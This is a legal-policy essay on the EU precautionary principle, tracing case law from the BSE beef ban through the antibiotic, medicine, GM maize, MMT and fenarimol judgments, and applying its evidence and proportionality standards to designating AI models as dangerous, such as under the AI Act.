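# Proportionate and provisional measures under the EU precautionary principle, and their use in designating AI models as dangerous

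## The Commission's 2000 guidance and what it means to designate an AI model

The precautionary principle in European Union law allows authorities to take protective measures against a risk before anyone has established that the risk exists or how large it is. It applies when an authority suspects that a product or practice could do serious harm, but scientists cannot yet measure that harm. The authority still has to decide now, because doing nothing leaves people exposed to whatever danger there is.

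The EU's main guidance on acting under scientific uncertainty is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), or "the Communication". The Commission, the EU's executive body, wrote it with health and the environment in mind. Regulators and AI companies now face a similar choice when nobody can say with confidence whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

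### From mad cow disease to a policy paper

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, was first identified in the United Kingdom in 1986. It destroys the brains of cattle, and no test could detect it in a living animal during its incubation period of several years. Scientists thought it had probably come from feed containing the remains of sheep with a related disease, scrapie. The British government restricted such feed from 1988 and then banned the sale of the offal most likely to carry the infection.

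On 20 March 1996 the British government's independent scientific advisers reported ten cases of a variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans, among people under 42. They had no direct evidence of a link with BSE but thought exposure to it was the most likely explanation. Two days later the EU's veterinary committee concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passed to humans. On 27 March the Commission banned the United Kingdom from exporting cattle, beef and many other cattle products to any country. It said the ban was a temporary emergency measure, imposed because the Commission could not exclude a risk of transmission.

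The United Kingdom sued and lost. In *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), the Court of Justice held that when it is uncertain whether a risk to human health exists, or how far it extends, the institutions could act without waiting for its reality and seriousness to become fully apparent. Later cases rely on this passage, which does not contain the words "precautionary principle"; later courts added that label.

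Beef was also a trade matter, as were the other disputes of the time. European Sources Online's *The precautionary principle, April 2000* (2000), a background guide, lists the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef and the fight over genetically modified crops beside the BSE affair. The worry was that a government allowed to act on unproven risks could also shut out a competitor's goods and call that safety. Leon Brittan, then the EU's trade commissioner, told a World Trade Organization (WTO) meeting in March 1999 that precaution was a legitimate idea but that an open-ended, undefined version was dangerous.

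In April 1999 the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, asked the Commission for "clear and effective guidelines". That October the Commission's new president, Romano Prodi, said that scientific information is always incomplete. He asked how much concern there must be, and in whose mind, before a government restricts trade, and how complete the knowledge must become before the government drops the restriction.

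The Commission adopted its guidance on the precautionary principle on 2 February 2000. That day's press release, the European Commission's *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), presents the principle as a basis for action when science cannot give a clear answer, but denies that it justifies ignoring the evidence or taking protectionist decisions. These two aims are in tension, and most of the conditions in the guidance make sense as attempts to serve both.

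### What is law and what is guidance

The Communication changes no treaty or statute. The European Commission wrote that it was "only intended to serve as general guidance". The binding provisions are in the treaties and legislation. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) bases the EU's environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it. (Older documents cite this provision as Article 130r or Article 174, its earlier numbers.) According to Leonelli (2021), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, the only definition in EU legislation is in Article 7 of the General Food Law. That article lets authorities adopt provisional measures while they wait for better information, if an assessment of the available information identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists.

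The rest of the law comes from the EU courts. Companies that challenge an EU measure go first to the General Court (called the Court of First Instance until 2009), and the Court of Justice hears appeals. In a dispute over insecticides and bees, the General Court ruled in 2018 on restrictions that the Commission had placed on three substances, and the Court of Justice decided an appeal by the manufacturer Bayer in *Case C‑499/18 P* (2021). On complex technical questions, both courts look for a manifest error, meaning a plain mistake, or for an abuse or clear overstepping of the authority's powers, rather than redoing the science.

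In the 2018 judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, the General Court treated the precautionary principle as a general principle of EU law that covers public health and safety as well as the environment. The court also limited the principle to governing how authorities use powers that other rules have given them. An authority that has no power to restrict a product therefore cannot gain one from the principle.

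When an EU institution publishes guidelines on how it will use its discretion, judges can check its measures against them, as long as the guidelines do not depart from the Treaty. The Court of First Instance accepted this in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), in which a drug company challenged the EU's withdrawal of bacitracin zinc, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. Alpharma argued, among other things, that the withdrawal did not fit the Communication. That argument failed because the Council had withdrawn the antibiotic in December 1998, more than a year before the Communication came out, and an October 1998 draft was only a discussion paper. But the court added that parts of the Communication could reflect the law as it already stood in 1998, since the Commission had set out its existing practice as well as its plans. By 2018 the General Court was copying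 the Communication's definitions into its own reasoning.

In December 2000, national governments endorsed the "broad lines" of the Communication in a Council resolution, which Agence Europe printed in full, and called on the Commission to apply its guidelines systematically. The EU's heads of government, meeting at Nice that month, only noted the resolution (European Council, *Presidency Conclusions*, 2000).

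### Hazard, risk and what society will accept

A hazard is something capable of causing harm, and a risk is the probability of that harm combined with its severity. The British ban on certain offal reduced the risk from infected spinal cords because fewer people were likely to eat them, though the cords themselves were just as hazardous as before.

Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of a risk. The European Commission divides it into four steps:

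1. Hazard identification: find the agent that may do harm.
2. Hazard characterisation: work out how serious the harm is and, if possible, how much of the agent it takes to cause it.
3. Appraisal of exposure: estimate how likely people or the environment are to come into contact with the agent.
4. Risk characterisation: combine the first three into an estimate of probability and severity, with the uncertainties stated.

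A gap in knowledge at any step of a risk assessment carries through to the last. In March 1996 the gaps began at the first step, because no one could confirm that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) in cattle had caused variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in humans.

In risk management, the authority decides what to do about the estimate. This requires a political rather than scientific decision about the chosen level of protection, which is the most risk that society should have to bear. The General Court leaves that decision to the institutions with political responsibility, which may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might appear only after a delay. They must aim for a high level of protection, though not necessarily the highest technically possible, and they cannot aim for zero risk, which does not exist in practice.

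The Commission took care to distinguish the precautionary principle from the ordinary caution of scientists. When toxicologists set an acceptable daily intake for a substance, they include a safety factor, which is larger when they have less data. That caution is part of risk assessment. The precautionary principle is part of risk management and typically applies when the data are too poor even for safety factors to work.

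Leonelli doubts that scientific and political judgments can be separated so cleanly. In Leonelli's view, the point at which a risk becomes worth regulating is never purely scientific, because it depends on how cautious a model the assessors chose and how much weight they gave to what they did not know. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust anyone who presents a threshold as simply a product of the data. The division still helps assign responsibility, since scientists have to defend their estimate of the risk and politicians have to defend how much risk they will tolerate. The Council's resolution asked for the people who do the two jobs to be functionally separate.

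### Whether to act, and how

The Communication separates two decisions that people tend to conflate in public debate. The first is whether to act at all. The European Commission calls this an "eminently political" decision and accepts that doing nothing can be a proper response. The decision arises only after someone has identified a possible harm and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the risk with enough certainty. How much evidence the courts require is a separate question, but mere conjecture is never enough.

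The authority's second decision is what to do. It can impose a ban, but it can also fund research, warn the public, issue a recommendation, tighten controls or set a provisional limit. Whatever it chooses must satisfy five general principles.

- Proportionality: the authority fits the measure to the chosen level of protection, considers less restrictive ways of reaching the same level, and does not aim at zero risk.
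- Non-discrimination: it treats comparable situations alike, and different situations differently, unless it has objective grounds for doing otherwise.
- Consistency: the measure resembles, in kind and in scope, those already in force in equivalent areas where all the scientific data are available.
- Examination of the benefits and costs of action and lack of action: the authority compares the two over the short and the long term, and counts more than money.
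- Examination of scientific developments: it keeps the measure while the data remain inconclusive and the risk still looks too high, and re-examines it as research comes in.

Consistency gets the least attention of the five and may be the most telling. It means that the response to a poorly understood danger should be in line with what authorities have already chosen for well understood ones, so a lack of knowledge alone is a weak reason for harsher measures.

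All five apply to every risk management measure, including those based on complete data, and the Commission wrote that precaution is "no excuse for derogating" from them. The principle is therefore not a lighter regime for emergencies, as it is often pictured. An authority that invokes it may know less about the risk when it acts, but it must still justify the measure. A thin assessment can make that harder, because it is difficult to show that a restriction is proportionate to a danger of unknown size. The Commission did concede, however, that an incomplete assessment may leave so few options that a total ban is the only possible response.

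The Communication's summary lists responsibility for producing the missing evidence as a sixth item, while the body discusses it under its own heading. EU law requires approval before sale for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Lawmakers presume that these substances are dangerous, and the company that wants to sell one must do the research needed to evaluate its risk. Where approval is not required, users, consumer groups or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. A precautionary measure can shift that burden to the producer, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule and wanted authorities to decide case by case.

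### Designating an AI model

Designating an AI model means placing it, by decision or by presumption, in a category that carries extra duties or safeguards. The EU's 2024 AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable of the models that can do many kinds of task. The computing power used to train a model can be enough to presume that it belongs in this category. AI companies also designate their own models under safety frameworks they write themselves, and a higher category usually brings stricter security and tighter limits on use.

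When the Commission designates a model under the AI Act, it is bound by the Act and by general principles of EU law such as proportionality. The Communication, written before anyone had such models in view, is at most guidance, and how far a court would hold the Commission to it is unsettled. It applies even less directly to a company that classifies its own model. The Council's resolution described the precautionary principle as concerning action by public authorities, so a private firm that follows the Commission's conditions does so by analogy. The firm also probably both estimates the risk and decides how much of it to tolerate, two jobs the Council wanted kept separate, and it sells the product as well.

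Many designations rest on little evidence, because someone suspects a dangerous capability or cannot rule it out, but no one has shown it. Leonelli sorts the uncertainties in risk regulation into three kinds, and all three apply to AI models. The first is uncertainty about the hazard, meaning whether the model can do the dangerous thing at all. A test can show that a model has an ability far more easily than that it lacks one, since a better prompt or an added tool may bring out what the testers missed. The second is uncertainty about the risk, since a model may answer hard questions about a pathogen correctly and still be of little use to a novice with no laboratory and no practical skill. The third is uncertainty about method, since two reasonable test designs can give different answers. Nobody should run the most direct experiment, letting people try to build a weapon with the model's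 help, so testers use quizzes and harmless stand-in tasks instead.

Anthropic, an American AI company, made a designation of this kind in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. It had designed these to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model crossed the danger threshold in its own framework, as it had for earlier models, but it had not determined that the model did. The reasoning is close to the Commission's in March 1996, except that Anthropic was acting on test results alone, while the Commission had ten patients whose illness it had to explain.

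## How much evidence a precautionary measure needs

Ten cases of a rare brain disease, with no direct evidence of their cause, were enough to justify a ban on all British beef exports. Since then, the EU courts have had to decide how much weaker the evidence can be before a precautionary measure becomes unlawful. They have never set a numerical threshold, but they have ruled that an authority may not act on conjecture and cannot be made to wait for proof.

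Both limits belong to a sequence that the General Court set out in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), its judgment on insecticides and bees. The authority first identifies something that might do harm, then assesses the risk. If the risk is higher than society should accept, the authority takes protective measures.

The court thought that identifying a possible harm needed no explanation, and it concentrated on how the risk is then assessed. Scientific experts must estimate the risk independently and openly, using the best data available. When the data are too poor for a full assessment, the experts must still assess the risk as far as they can, because the authority needs to understand what it is deciding. The Communication allows worst-case assumptions where data are missing. The General Court quoted that advice along with the Commission's warning that combining such assumptions exaggerates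 the real risk.

### Neither conjecture nor proof

The lower limit took its present form in two 2002 cases about antibiotics, and the courts have repeated it almost word for word since. An authority may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. The data must adequately support the risk but need not fully demonstrate it.

A court reviewing a precautionary measure considers only the data available when the authority acted. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance judged the EU institutions on what they knew, or should have known, when they adopted the ban. A company therefore cannot win by citing reassuring research published later. By the same logic, an authority cannot act without evidence and rely on later research to justify the measure.

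The court excluded hypothetical risks because no scientist can prove that an antibiotic in animal feed poses no danger now or in the future. A rule that accepted such risks would therefore ban every such additive on the market. The court thought such a rule even less suitable where the law already requires approval before sale, because an approval requirement is itself a precaution.

The evidence required also has an upper limit. A company cannot insist on conclusive evidence that a risk is real or that the harm would be serious, or on a complete risk assessment, which might take years of research. The authority may wait for that research or act on the evidence it has, at very short notice if necessary. The General Court added that nobody may require proof that no risk exists before a measure is lifted.

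When an authority sets its chosen level of protection, it may consider how severe a possible harm would be. Greater severity can justify stepping in at a lower probability, but the authority still needs evidence that the risk is more than imaginary.

### Two antibiotics in animal feed

For years farmers had mixed very small amounts of antibiotics into the feed of poultry, pigs and calves, which made the animals grow faster on less food. On 17 December 1998 the Council banned four of these additives (virginiamycin, bacitracin zinc, spiramycin and tylosin phosphate) and left four others on the market. Doctors also used all four banned antibiotics to treat people, as Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle*. Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, Europe's only manufacturer of bacitracin zinc, each went to court.

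The Council was worried about antibiotic resistance. Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic can develop the ability to survive it, and resistance to one antibiotic can extend to others of the same class. Experts broadly agreed that doctors' excessive and inappropriate use of antibiotics was the main cause of resistance in humans. Most also accepted that growth promoters in feed contributed to it, though no one had proved the link. They disagreed about how likely resistance was to pass from animals to people, and about how much harm that would do.

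Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, relying mainly on a report in which the Danish Veterinary Laboratory warned that the additive could make bacteria resistant to all streptogramins, the class of antibiotics it belongs to. The laboratory conceded that Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins and that there was no acute threat to public health, but it was concerned that doctors might need these drugs later and find them useless.

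The Commission sent the Danish material to its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition. In July 1998 the committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the data did not justify a ban. It said a full risk assessment would require measuring how much resistance came from livestock. Within a week Denmark produced an experiment on live rats, with new evidence that resistance could pass from animals to humans. The committee replied only that the study contained no new information, and the Council went ahead with the ban.

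Pfizer argued that the Council could not overrule its own scientific committee. The court disagreed because the committee's role was to advise. Its members had scientific legitimacy but lacked democratic legitimacy and political responsibility, and the decision about what risk to accept belonged to institutions that had both.

The court did require an institution that departs from a scientific committee's opinion to give specific reasons, of at least the same scientific quality as the opinion. According to the court's press release, reprinted by Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the institution must also carefully and impartially examine every relevant aspect of the case, including the committee's reasoning. Where the measure aims to protect health, only health reasons can justify the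 disagreement. The Council met this standard, partly because it had drawn heavily on the committee's analysis and then reached a different conclusion about what to do.

The rat study was harder for the institutions to rely on. The court refused to treat the committee's dismissive reply as a scientific opinion because the committee had not followed its own rules of procedure and had given no reasons. The institutions also cited another committee that had looked at the study, but the court did not accept it as a substitute because its members represented national governments and it did not publish its scientific analysis. Only exceptional circumstances could excuse the missing opinion. The court found that such circumstances existed because the institutions already had the committee's earlier opinion, Denmark's data and Pfizer's comments, and so knew enough to interpret the rat study themselves.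 Segnana considers this somewhat lenient, which seems right.

Pfizer also argued that resistance to virginiamycin would do little harm, because Danish doctors had successfully treated the infections in question, newer antibiotics could take over if streptogramins failed, and the resistant bacteria made only people with weak immune systems ill. The court rejected each point. The institutions had to consider the whole EU and not just Denmark, and resistance is practically irreversible once it has developed. Medicine benefits from having several antibiotics to choose from, and patients with weak immune systems have the greatest need for effective drugs.

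The remaining question was whether the ban was proportionate. The two companies accused the institutions of pursuing zero risk for political reasons, and Pfizer thought they should have waited for better science. The Commission, national governments and the drug industry had set up a research programme in 1997, and its first results were due in 2000. But the court held that the precautionary principle would be pointless if authorities had to wait until the harm appeared. On questions of farm policy it would overturn a measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate, and it found that this ban was not. Farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, though at some extra cost, and health took precedence over the companies' losses. The president of the Court of First Instance (1999) had already given health the same priority when refusing to suspend the ban during the litigation.

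In Alpharma's case, the Council banned bacitracin zinc without any opinion from the committee on that product. Nor did it wait for a working group on antibiotic resistance that was due to report in mid-1999. It relied on the committee's opinions about the other banned antibiotics, and on reports by the World Health Organisation and several national bodies. The court accepted that the institutions knew enough about related antibiotics to exclude from feed any product that doctors also used, without investigating each one separately.

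On 11 September 2002 the court dismissed both actions. It was satisfied by laboratory findings, an animal experiment, knowledge of related drugs and considerable expert concern, although nobody had shown that virginiamycin in feed had harmed any patient.

### Reasonable doubt and the burden of proof

Two months later, the Commission lost *Artegodan v Commission* (2002) in the Court of First Instance. The case concerned amphetamine-like appetite suppressants that doctors in several countries had prescribed for obesity for many years. In 1996 the EU's medicines committee reviewed the drugs because of a link to a rare and usually fatal lung disease. It found that patients lost two to five kilograms and regained the weight when they stopped, and it recommended keeping the drugs on sale with amended product information. In 1999 the committee decided instead that they were not effective enough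 to justify the risk, and in March 2000 the Commission ordered national governments to withdraw them.

In this case, the court explained that an authority needs "solid and convincing evidence" before it withdraws a medicine under scientific uncertainty. The evidence does not have to settle the scientific question, but it must reasonably raise doubts about whether the medicine is safe or effective.

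The manufacturers complained that letting the authority act on reasonable doubt put the burden of proof on them. A company applying for approval does bear that burden. Once a medicine is approved, however, the law presumes for a limited period that its benefits outweigh its risks, and the authority must prove that a ground for withdrawal exists. The court insisted that acting on reasonable doubt does not change this. The authority must still prove that the doubt exists, although that is easier than proving harm. If nobody produces any evidence, the medicine stays on the market, whereas it would be withdrawn if the burden were reversed.

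That distinction is sound, though it can be small in practice. When the General Court extended the standard to pesticides in 2018, it held that the Commission could meet its burden by showing that the studies behind an old approval were too limited to reveal all the risks, judged by approval criteria that lawmakers had since tightened. An authority can then use a gap in the company's data as evidence.

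In *Artegodan* the Commission could not meet even this reduced burden. It admitted that its medical data were the same as in 1996, apart from two new studies of poor quality. Doctors had since come to agree that an obesity drug should keep weight off in the long term. The court held that a new consensus could not justify withdrawing an approved medicine unless new data or information supported it.

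The medicines committee had written that it could not rule out a risk of heart valve damage with two of the drugs. The Court of First Instance took this to mean only that nobody could show the risk was absent, and noted that the committee had found no solid evidence that the drugs increased it.

This discussion of evidence was a second ground for the decision. The court had already found that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawals, and when the Commission appealed in 2003, the Court of Justice upheld the result for that reason alone. Later courts still adopted the evidence standard.

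### When legislation demands more

Reasonable doubt is the default standard of evidence, but legislation can set its own conditions for emergency measures. Two disputes about genetically modified maize tested whether a government could use the precautionary principle to bypass those conditions.

In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003), Italy had suspended trade in foods made from several types of modified maize. The companies had put them on the market through a simplified procedure for foods that are substantially equivalent to existing ones. EU law let a government suspend such foods temporarily if it had detailed grounds for considering them dangerous, but Italy's own health institute had found no risk to consumers. The Court of Justice ruled that Italy did not need a complete risk assessment, only one as complete as the circumstances allowed, but that it could not rely on general worries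 or untested suppositions. Because the simplified procedure had involved only a limited safety check, the court would accept evidence that pointed to a specific risk. A limited check before foods are sold therefore makes it easier to intervene later. *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*, a commentary on the ruling, asks in its subtitle whether both sides had won.

Italy did worse in *Fidenato* (2017). It had banned the cultivation of MON 810 maize, although the EU's food safety authority found nothing in the Italian evidence to change its earlier favourable view. Prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato and other farmers who planted it anyway. The legislation allowed emergency measures only where it was "evident" that a product was likely to constitute a serious risk. Italy hoped that the precautionary principle, as defined in the General Food Law, would let it act on less evidence.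 The Court of Justice held that the principle did not relax the statutory condition. It explained that genetically modified foods, unlike many others, had already gone through a full scientific assessment before sale, so lawmakers had good reason to require more evidence for an emergency ban.

### Does the threshold keep anything out?

A sceptic could say that this evidence requirement rules out very few measures. Scientists have published something worrying about most products they have studied at length, and doubt is easiest to raise about the products people understand least. A company that challenges a measure then faces a deferential court. To establish a manifest error, it must produce enough evidence to make the authority's account of the facts implausible, and judges will not choose between two plausible scientific views. The antibiotics cases fit this view rather well, since the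 Council won one after departing from its scientific committee's advice and the other without any advice on the product.

In *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, Garnett and Parsons (2017) examined EU laws and court decisions and found no clear rule about how much uncertainty, or how serious a hazard, justifies invoking the principle. Lawmakers had not followed the Commission's guidance consistently. The courts had done better, and tended to require plausible evidence of a hazard.

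The best reply is that authorities do sometimes lose. The Commission lost *Artegodan*, and Italy failed to win a broader reading of the rules in *Fidenato*. In 2001 the EFTA Court, which hears disputes involving Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, ruled against Norway for blocking fortified cornflakes on the ground that Norwegians did not need the extra nutrients. Authorities can also fail the standard by being too lenient. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, and held that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about a substance's safety should in principle lead to refusal.

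The restrictions failed, though, because the Commission lacked the legal power and had no new data, Italy could not meet a condition written into the statute, and Norway had not assessed a danger at all. The judges in these cases never rejected a respectable body of evidence for a danger as insufficient. Segnana noticed the same pattern in the antibiotics judgments, where the court was strict about how the institutions obtained their scientific evidence but lenient about what they concluded from it. Segnana approves, arguing that scientists should not decide what risks society will accept. That seems right, but it means that an authority with mediocre evidence and a careful procedure has a good chance of winning, so the lower limit on evidence mainly constrains authorities that have not done the required groundwork.

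### Three kinds of evidence about an AI model

If the Commission designated an AI model on precautionary grounds, judges would probably start from these two limits, subject to any conditions in the AI Act. A company that classifies its own model can apply them only by analogy. In either case, the concern might be that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

A scenario that describes how a model could help at each step, when nobody has tested whether it can, is the weakest basis for a designation. It falls below the lower limit however frightening it is, but it is a good reason to run tests, which restrict nobody. The General Court excluded suppositions without a well-founded basis even for reopening the approval of a pesticide, where a relatively small doubt is enough. The scenario gains weight if testers have already found the ability in closely related models, much as the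 Council reasoned from other antibiotics to bacitracin zinc. The designator would then have to show that the models are alike in the relevant respect.

A test that fails to rule the capability out is harder to classify, because people use that phrase in two ways. Sometimes they mean that no test could prove the capability absent. This is true of every model, including harmless ones, and it resembles the remark about heart valves that the court in *Artegodan* gave so little weight. A designation based on it alone would in effect be aiming at zero risk. At other times they mean that the model succeeds at tasks earlier models failed, so the old argument for its safety no longer works. That is much closer to solid evidence of reasonable doubt. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 appears to be of this second kind, although the strength of the case depends on how good the tests were. *Monsanto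 Agricoltura Italia* also helps the designator a little, because general-purpose AI models need no EU approval before release, so there is usually no thorough official assessment for the new evidence to overcome.

A measured increase in what users can do is the strongest evidence of the three. Testers might give one group of novices the model and another only the internet, and find that the first group does clearly better on a harmless stand-in task. If the experiment is sound, this evidence passes the lower limit, and the upper limit then matters. The developer could not demand that everyone wait for an attack, or for proof that the novices would have finished a weapon, just as Pfizer could not rely on the patients whom Danish doctors had cured.

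The designator would still have to compare the result with its chosen level of protection, because a small gain on an easy task may leave the risk below that level. If a good experiment found no gain, anyone who still wanted to designate the model would be in the Council's position after its committee's opinion on virginiamycin. They would have to give reasons at least as scientific as the finding they rejected.

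## How courts test whether a measure is proportionate

Even when an authority has enough evidence to act, a company can argue that the chosen measure goes too far. Pfizer argued this about its antibiotic and lost. EU judges settle such disputes with the proportionality test, which they were already applying to EU measures in 1970, more than two decades before the treaties mentioned precaution.

### Suitable, necessary and not excessive

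A measure is suitable if it can help achieve a legitimate aim. It is necessary if no less burdensome measure would achieve that aim equally well. It is excessive if its burdens are out of proportion to the aim, even when nothing milder would work.

The aim of a precautionary measure is the level of protection that politicians have chosen, so whether the measure is proportionate depends heavily on that choice. Suppose a cleaning product poisons 100 people a year, a warning label would cut that to 40, and a ban would cut it to almost none. A government prepared to accept 50 cases has to use the label, because it meets that aim and restricts the seller less. If the government is prepared to accept only ten, it may ban the product, because the label would still leave 40. Both governments have read the science correctly, but the stricter political choice justifies the stricter measure. A company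 cannot win a challenge by pointing to a milder measure that would satisfy only a less strict government.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Case Law*, a law firm's summary of the judgments, the choice of level must itself respect proportionality, non-discrimination and the priority of health over economic interests.

The European Commission wanted authorities to consider milder options, including tighter controls, provisional limits, treatment that makes a product safer, measures to reduce people's exposure to it and advice for the groups most at risk. Authorities should also ask whether a safer product could replace the suspect one.

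The Commission accepted that a total ban can be the only possible response, but considered it disproportionate in other cases. Both positions follow from the proportionality test. Controls work only if inspectors know what to look for, and there was no test for BSE in live cattle, so anything short of a ban was hard to enforce. Early, firm action is also easier to justify when harm develops slowly. If exposure today may cause illness in ten or twenty years, the authority can reduce that risk only now, so it has to count the later illness when judging whether a quick restriction is proportionate.

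For AI models, courts would apply the test more to the duties that follow from a designation than to the designation itself. On the same evidence, a category that requires a developer to run more tests and report the results is much easier to justify than one that keeps the model off the market.

### A cap on a fuel additive

MMT (methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl) is a manganese compound that raises the octane level of unleaded petrol and protects the valves of older cars designed for leaded petrol. Fuel companies had used it for over 30 years without any EU-wide restriction when the European Parliament and the Council capped the amount allowed in fuel in April 2009. Afton Chemical, part of the group that produced the most MMT, challenged the cap in the English High Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Court upheld the cap on 8 July 2010 in *Afton Chemical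 Limited v Secretary of State for Transport*.

The limit was 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from 1 January 2011, falling to 2 milligrams from 1 January 2014. Filling stations also had to display "Contains metallic additives" wherever they sold fuel with any metal additive. Lawmakers imposed the limit while waiting for a test method. They told the Commission to develop one, assess the risks to health and the environment, and report by 31 December 2012. The assessment could justify cutting the limit to zero, and nobody could raise the limit without it.

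The evidence on MMT was poor. No public or independent body had assessed what it does to human health. The industry studies contradicted one another, and the court observed that their conclusions depended on whether car makers or MMT producers had carried them out. The Commission had proposed neither a ban nor a cap, and left the health risks aside because it expected the EU's chemicals rules to deal with them later. Parliament's environment committee at first wanted a complete ban from 2010 and cited no science for it. It later held a workshop at which Afton spoke, and considered several critical studies, including one by car makers' associations in Canada. The Council pointed to studies from 2004 and to a 2006 declaration on metals and the nervous system that recommended an end to manganese compounds in fuel.

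Afton argued that the limits had no scientific basis and amounted to a disguised ban. At 6 milligrams, MMT no longer protects the valves of older cars, and at 2 milligrams it has no useful effect on octane. Kokott (2010), in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*, noted that hardly anyone contested these points. (An Advocate General gives the court a non-binding opinion before it decides.) But Kokott found that other additives could protect the older cars, so the limits hurt Afton's sales but not the cars' owners.

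Afton also suggested voluntary measures as a milder alternative. The Commission's impact assessment had concluded that these could prevent the risks just as well. Kokott replied that Parliament and the Council were free to draw their own conclusions from the same information, and that they, unlike the Commission, had considered the health risks.

The court dealt briefly with each part of the proportionality test. It found the cap suitable because a cap reduces the quantity of a substance that might do harm. It found the cap necessary given the possible damage to health and engines and the difficulty of developing a test, and it stressed that the limit was temporary and could be amended. On the burdens, it noted that the limit fell in stages and that lawmakers would revisit it after the assessment. Afton's EU sales were also small, at less than 0.5% of worldwide MMT sales in 2008, and some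 member states, including Germany, had already banned MMT in fuel.

The label was easier to justify. It cost little because less than 0.1% of the fuel sold in the EU contained metal additives. Drivers needed the information because using such fuel could invalidate a car's warranty, and the cap could not replace the label because the cap covered only MMT.

The court's answer on the figures is the most questionable part of the judgment. It held that since nobody knew what harm MMT might do, nobody could say more precisely which limit would prevent it. This excuses the lawmakers from explaining why they chose 2 milligrams and not 4. But requiring a scientific derivation for every cap would be worse, because an authority facing an unmeasured risk could never defend a partial limit and would have a strong reason to ban the product outright. The court's reasoning would also help defend the AI Act's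 use of training computation as a threshold, because nobody can calculate the exact amount at which a model becomes dangerous.

Afton was probably right that the cap would work as a ban. TNO (2024), a Dutch research organisation, describes the European rules as "an effective ban" on metal additives. The court's reliance on the cap being temporary also looks less justified in hindsight. The directive originally said that the limit "shall be revised" in light of the assessment, but under a later version of the article, *Metallic additives*, Parliament and the Council only "may" revise it.

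### Eighteen months for a fungicide

On 22 December 2010, the Court of Justice ruled on a shorter-lasting measure in *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute*. Companies could sell a pesticide in the EU only if its active substance was on an approved list, and substances were normally listed for up to ten years at a time. Gowan wanted fenarimol, a fungicide already in use, added to the list. The concern was that fenarimol might interfere with hormones, an effect called endocrine disruption.

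The scientific assessment mostly favoured Gowan. In 1996 the United Kingdom, which carried it out for the EU, supported approval on the condition that Gowan supplied further information. In 2000 the Commission asked for a study of fish over their whole life cycle. The British assessors concluded from it that the long-term risk to fish was acceptable without further precautions, and a working group of national experts endorsed the result in January 2004. However, fenarimol had reduced the fertility of male rats, and the EU's scientific committee on plants considered this relevant to people.

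In October 2004 a Commission working document recommended approving fenarimol for ten years. Several national governments objected, and in August 2005 the Commission told Gowan that it might refuse approval altogether. Gowan offered to give up some of the uses it had asked for. The Commission's next draft cut the period to seven years and allowed fewer uses than Gowan had offered to accept. The committee of national representatives could not agree on that draft either, and the Commission reduced the period to 18 months.

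Under the final directive, adopted in December 2006, the approval ran from 1 January 2007 to 30 June 2008. Growers could use fenarimol on tomatoes, aubergines, melons, greenhouse peppers and cucumbers, and ornamental and nursery plants. They could not spray it from the air, and home gardeners could not use it. The Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD) was still working on standard tests for hormonal effects, and Gowan had to supply new studies of these effects within two years after the OECD adopted those tests. The European Commission (2006) explained that it meant to approve only uses it had assessed and found acceptable, and that any other use would first need a complete assessment.

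Gowan lost most of its business because its main market had been vines, apples, pears, peaches and other crops outside the approved list. It argued that it had submitted every relevant study, that the assessors had found the risk acceptable, and that the Commission was now in effect demanding proof of zero risk. It quoted the Communication in support, and also argued that the restrictions amounted to a ban.

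The court disagreed on each point. The directive did not contradict the scientific assessment, because it approved the substance. The concerns about hormones were more than hypothetical, since national governments had presented scientific evidence, the Commission could cite several studies, and the OECD's tests were unfinished. The restrictions suited the aim because the Commission had tried to balance farm production, health, the environment and Gowan's interest in approval. They were also necessary, in the court's view, because Gowan could apply to renew the approval after 18 months, and other uses could be added to the list after a full assessment.

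That last step is weak, because Gowan's chance of renewal made the restrictions easier to bear but does not show that they were necessary. The court never asked whether the obvious alternative, the Commission's own draft for a seven-year approval with the same new studies required, would have protected people equally well. The Commission's reason for the shorter period was that it would force an early reassessment. But it could have ordered one without letting the approval lapse, because the legislation allowed a review at any time if there were signs that a substance no longer met the criteria.

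The case illustrates how the chosen level of protection affects how strict a measure is. The judgment mentions no new experiment on fenarimol between the ten-year proposal and the 18-month approval. Several governments had decided that the remaining risk was too high, so the measure became stricter.

### Treating comparable products alike

Even a proportionate measure is unlawful if it discriminates. The European Commission warned authorities not to use a product's country of origin or production method as a pretext for arbitrary differences in treatment. The cap on MMT met this condition because it applied to every producer and importer throughout the EU.

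Afton complained about a different kind of inequality, which was that lawmakers had capped MMT but not other metal additives, including CMT, a close chemical relative that also contains manganese. The institutions replied that nobody used or imported the other manganese additives in the EU. Afton could not disprove this, so the Court of Justice held that the products were not in comparable situations.

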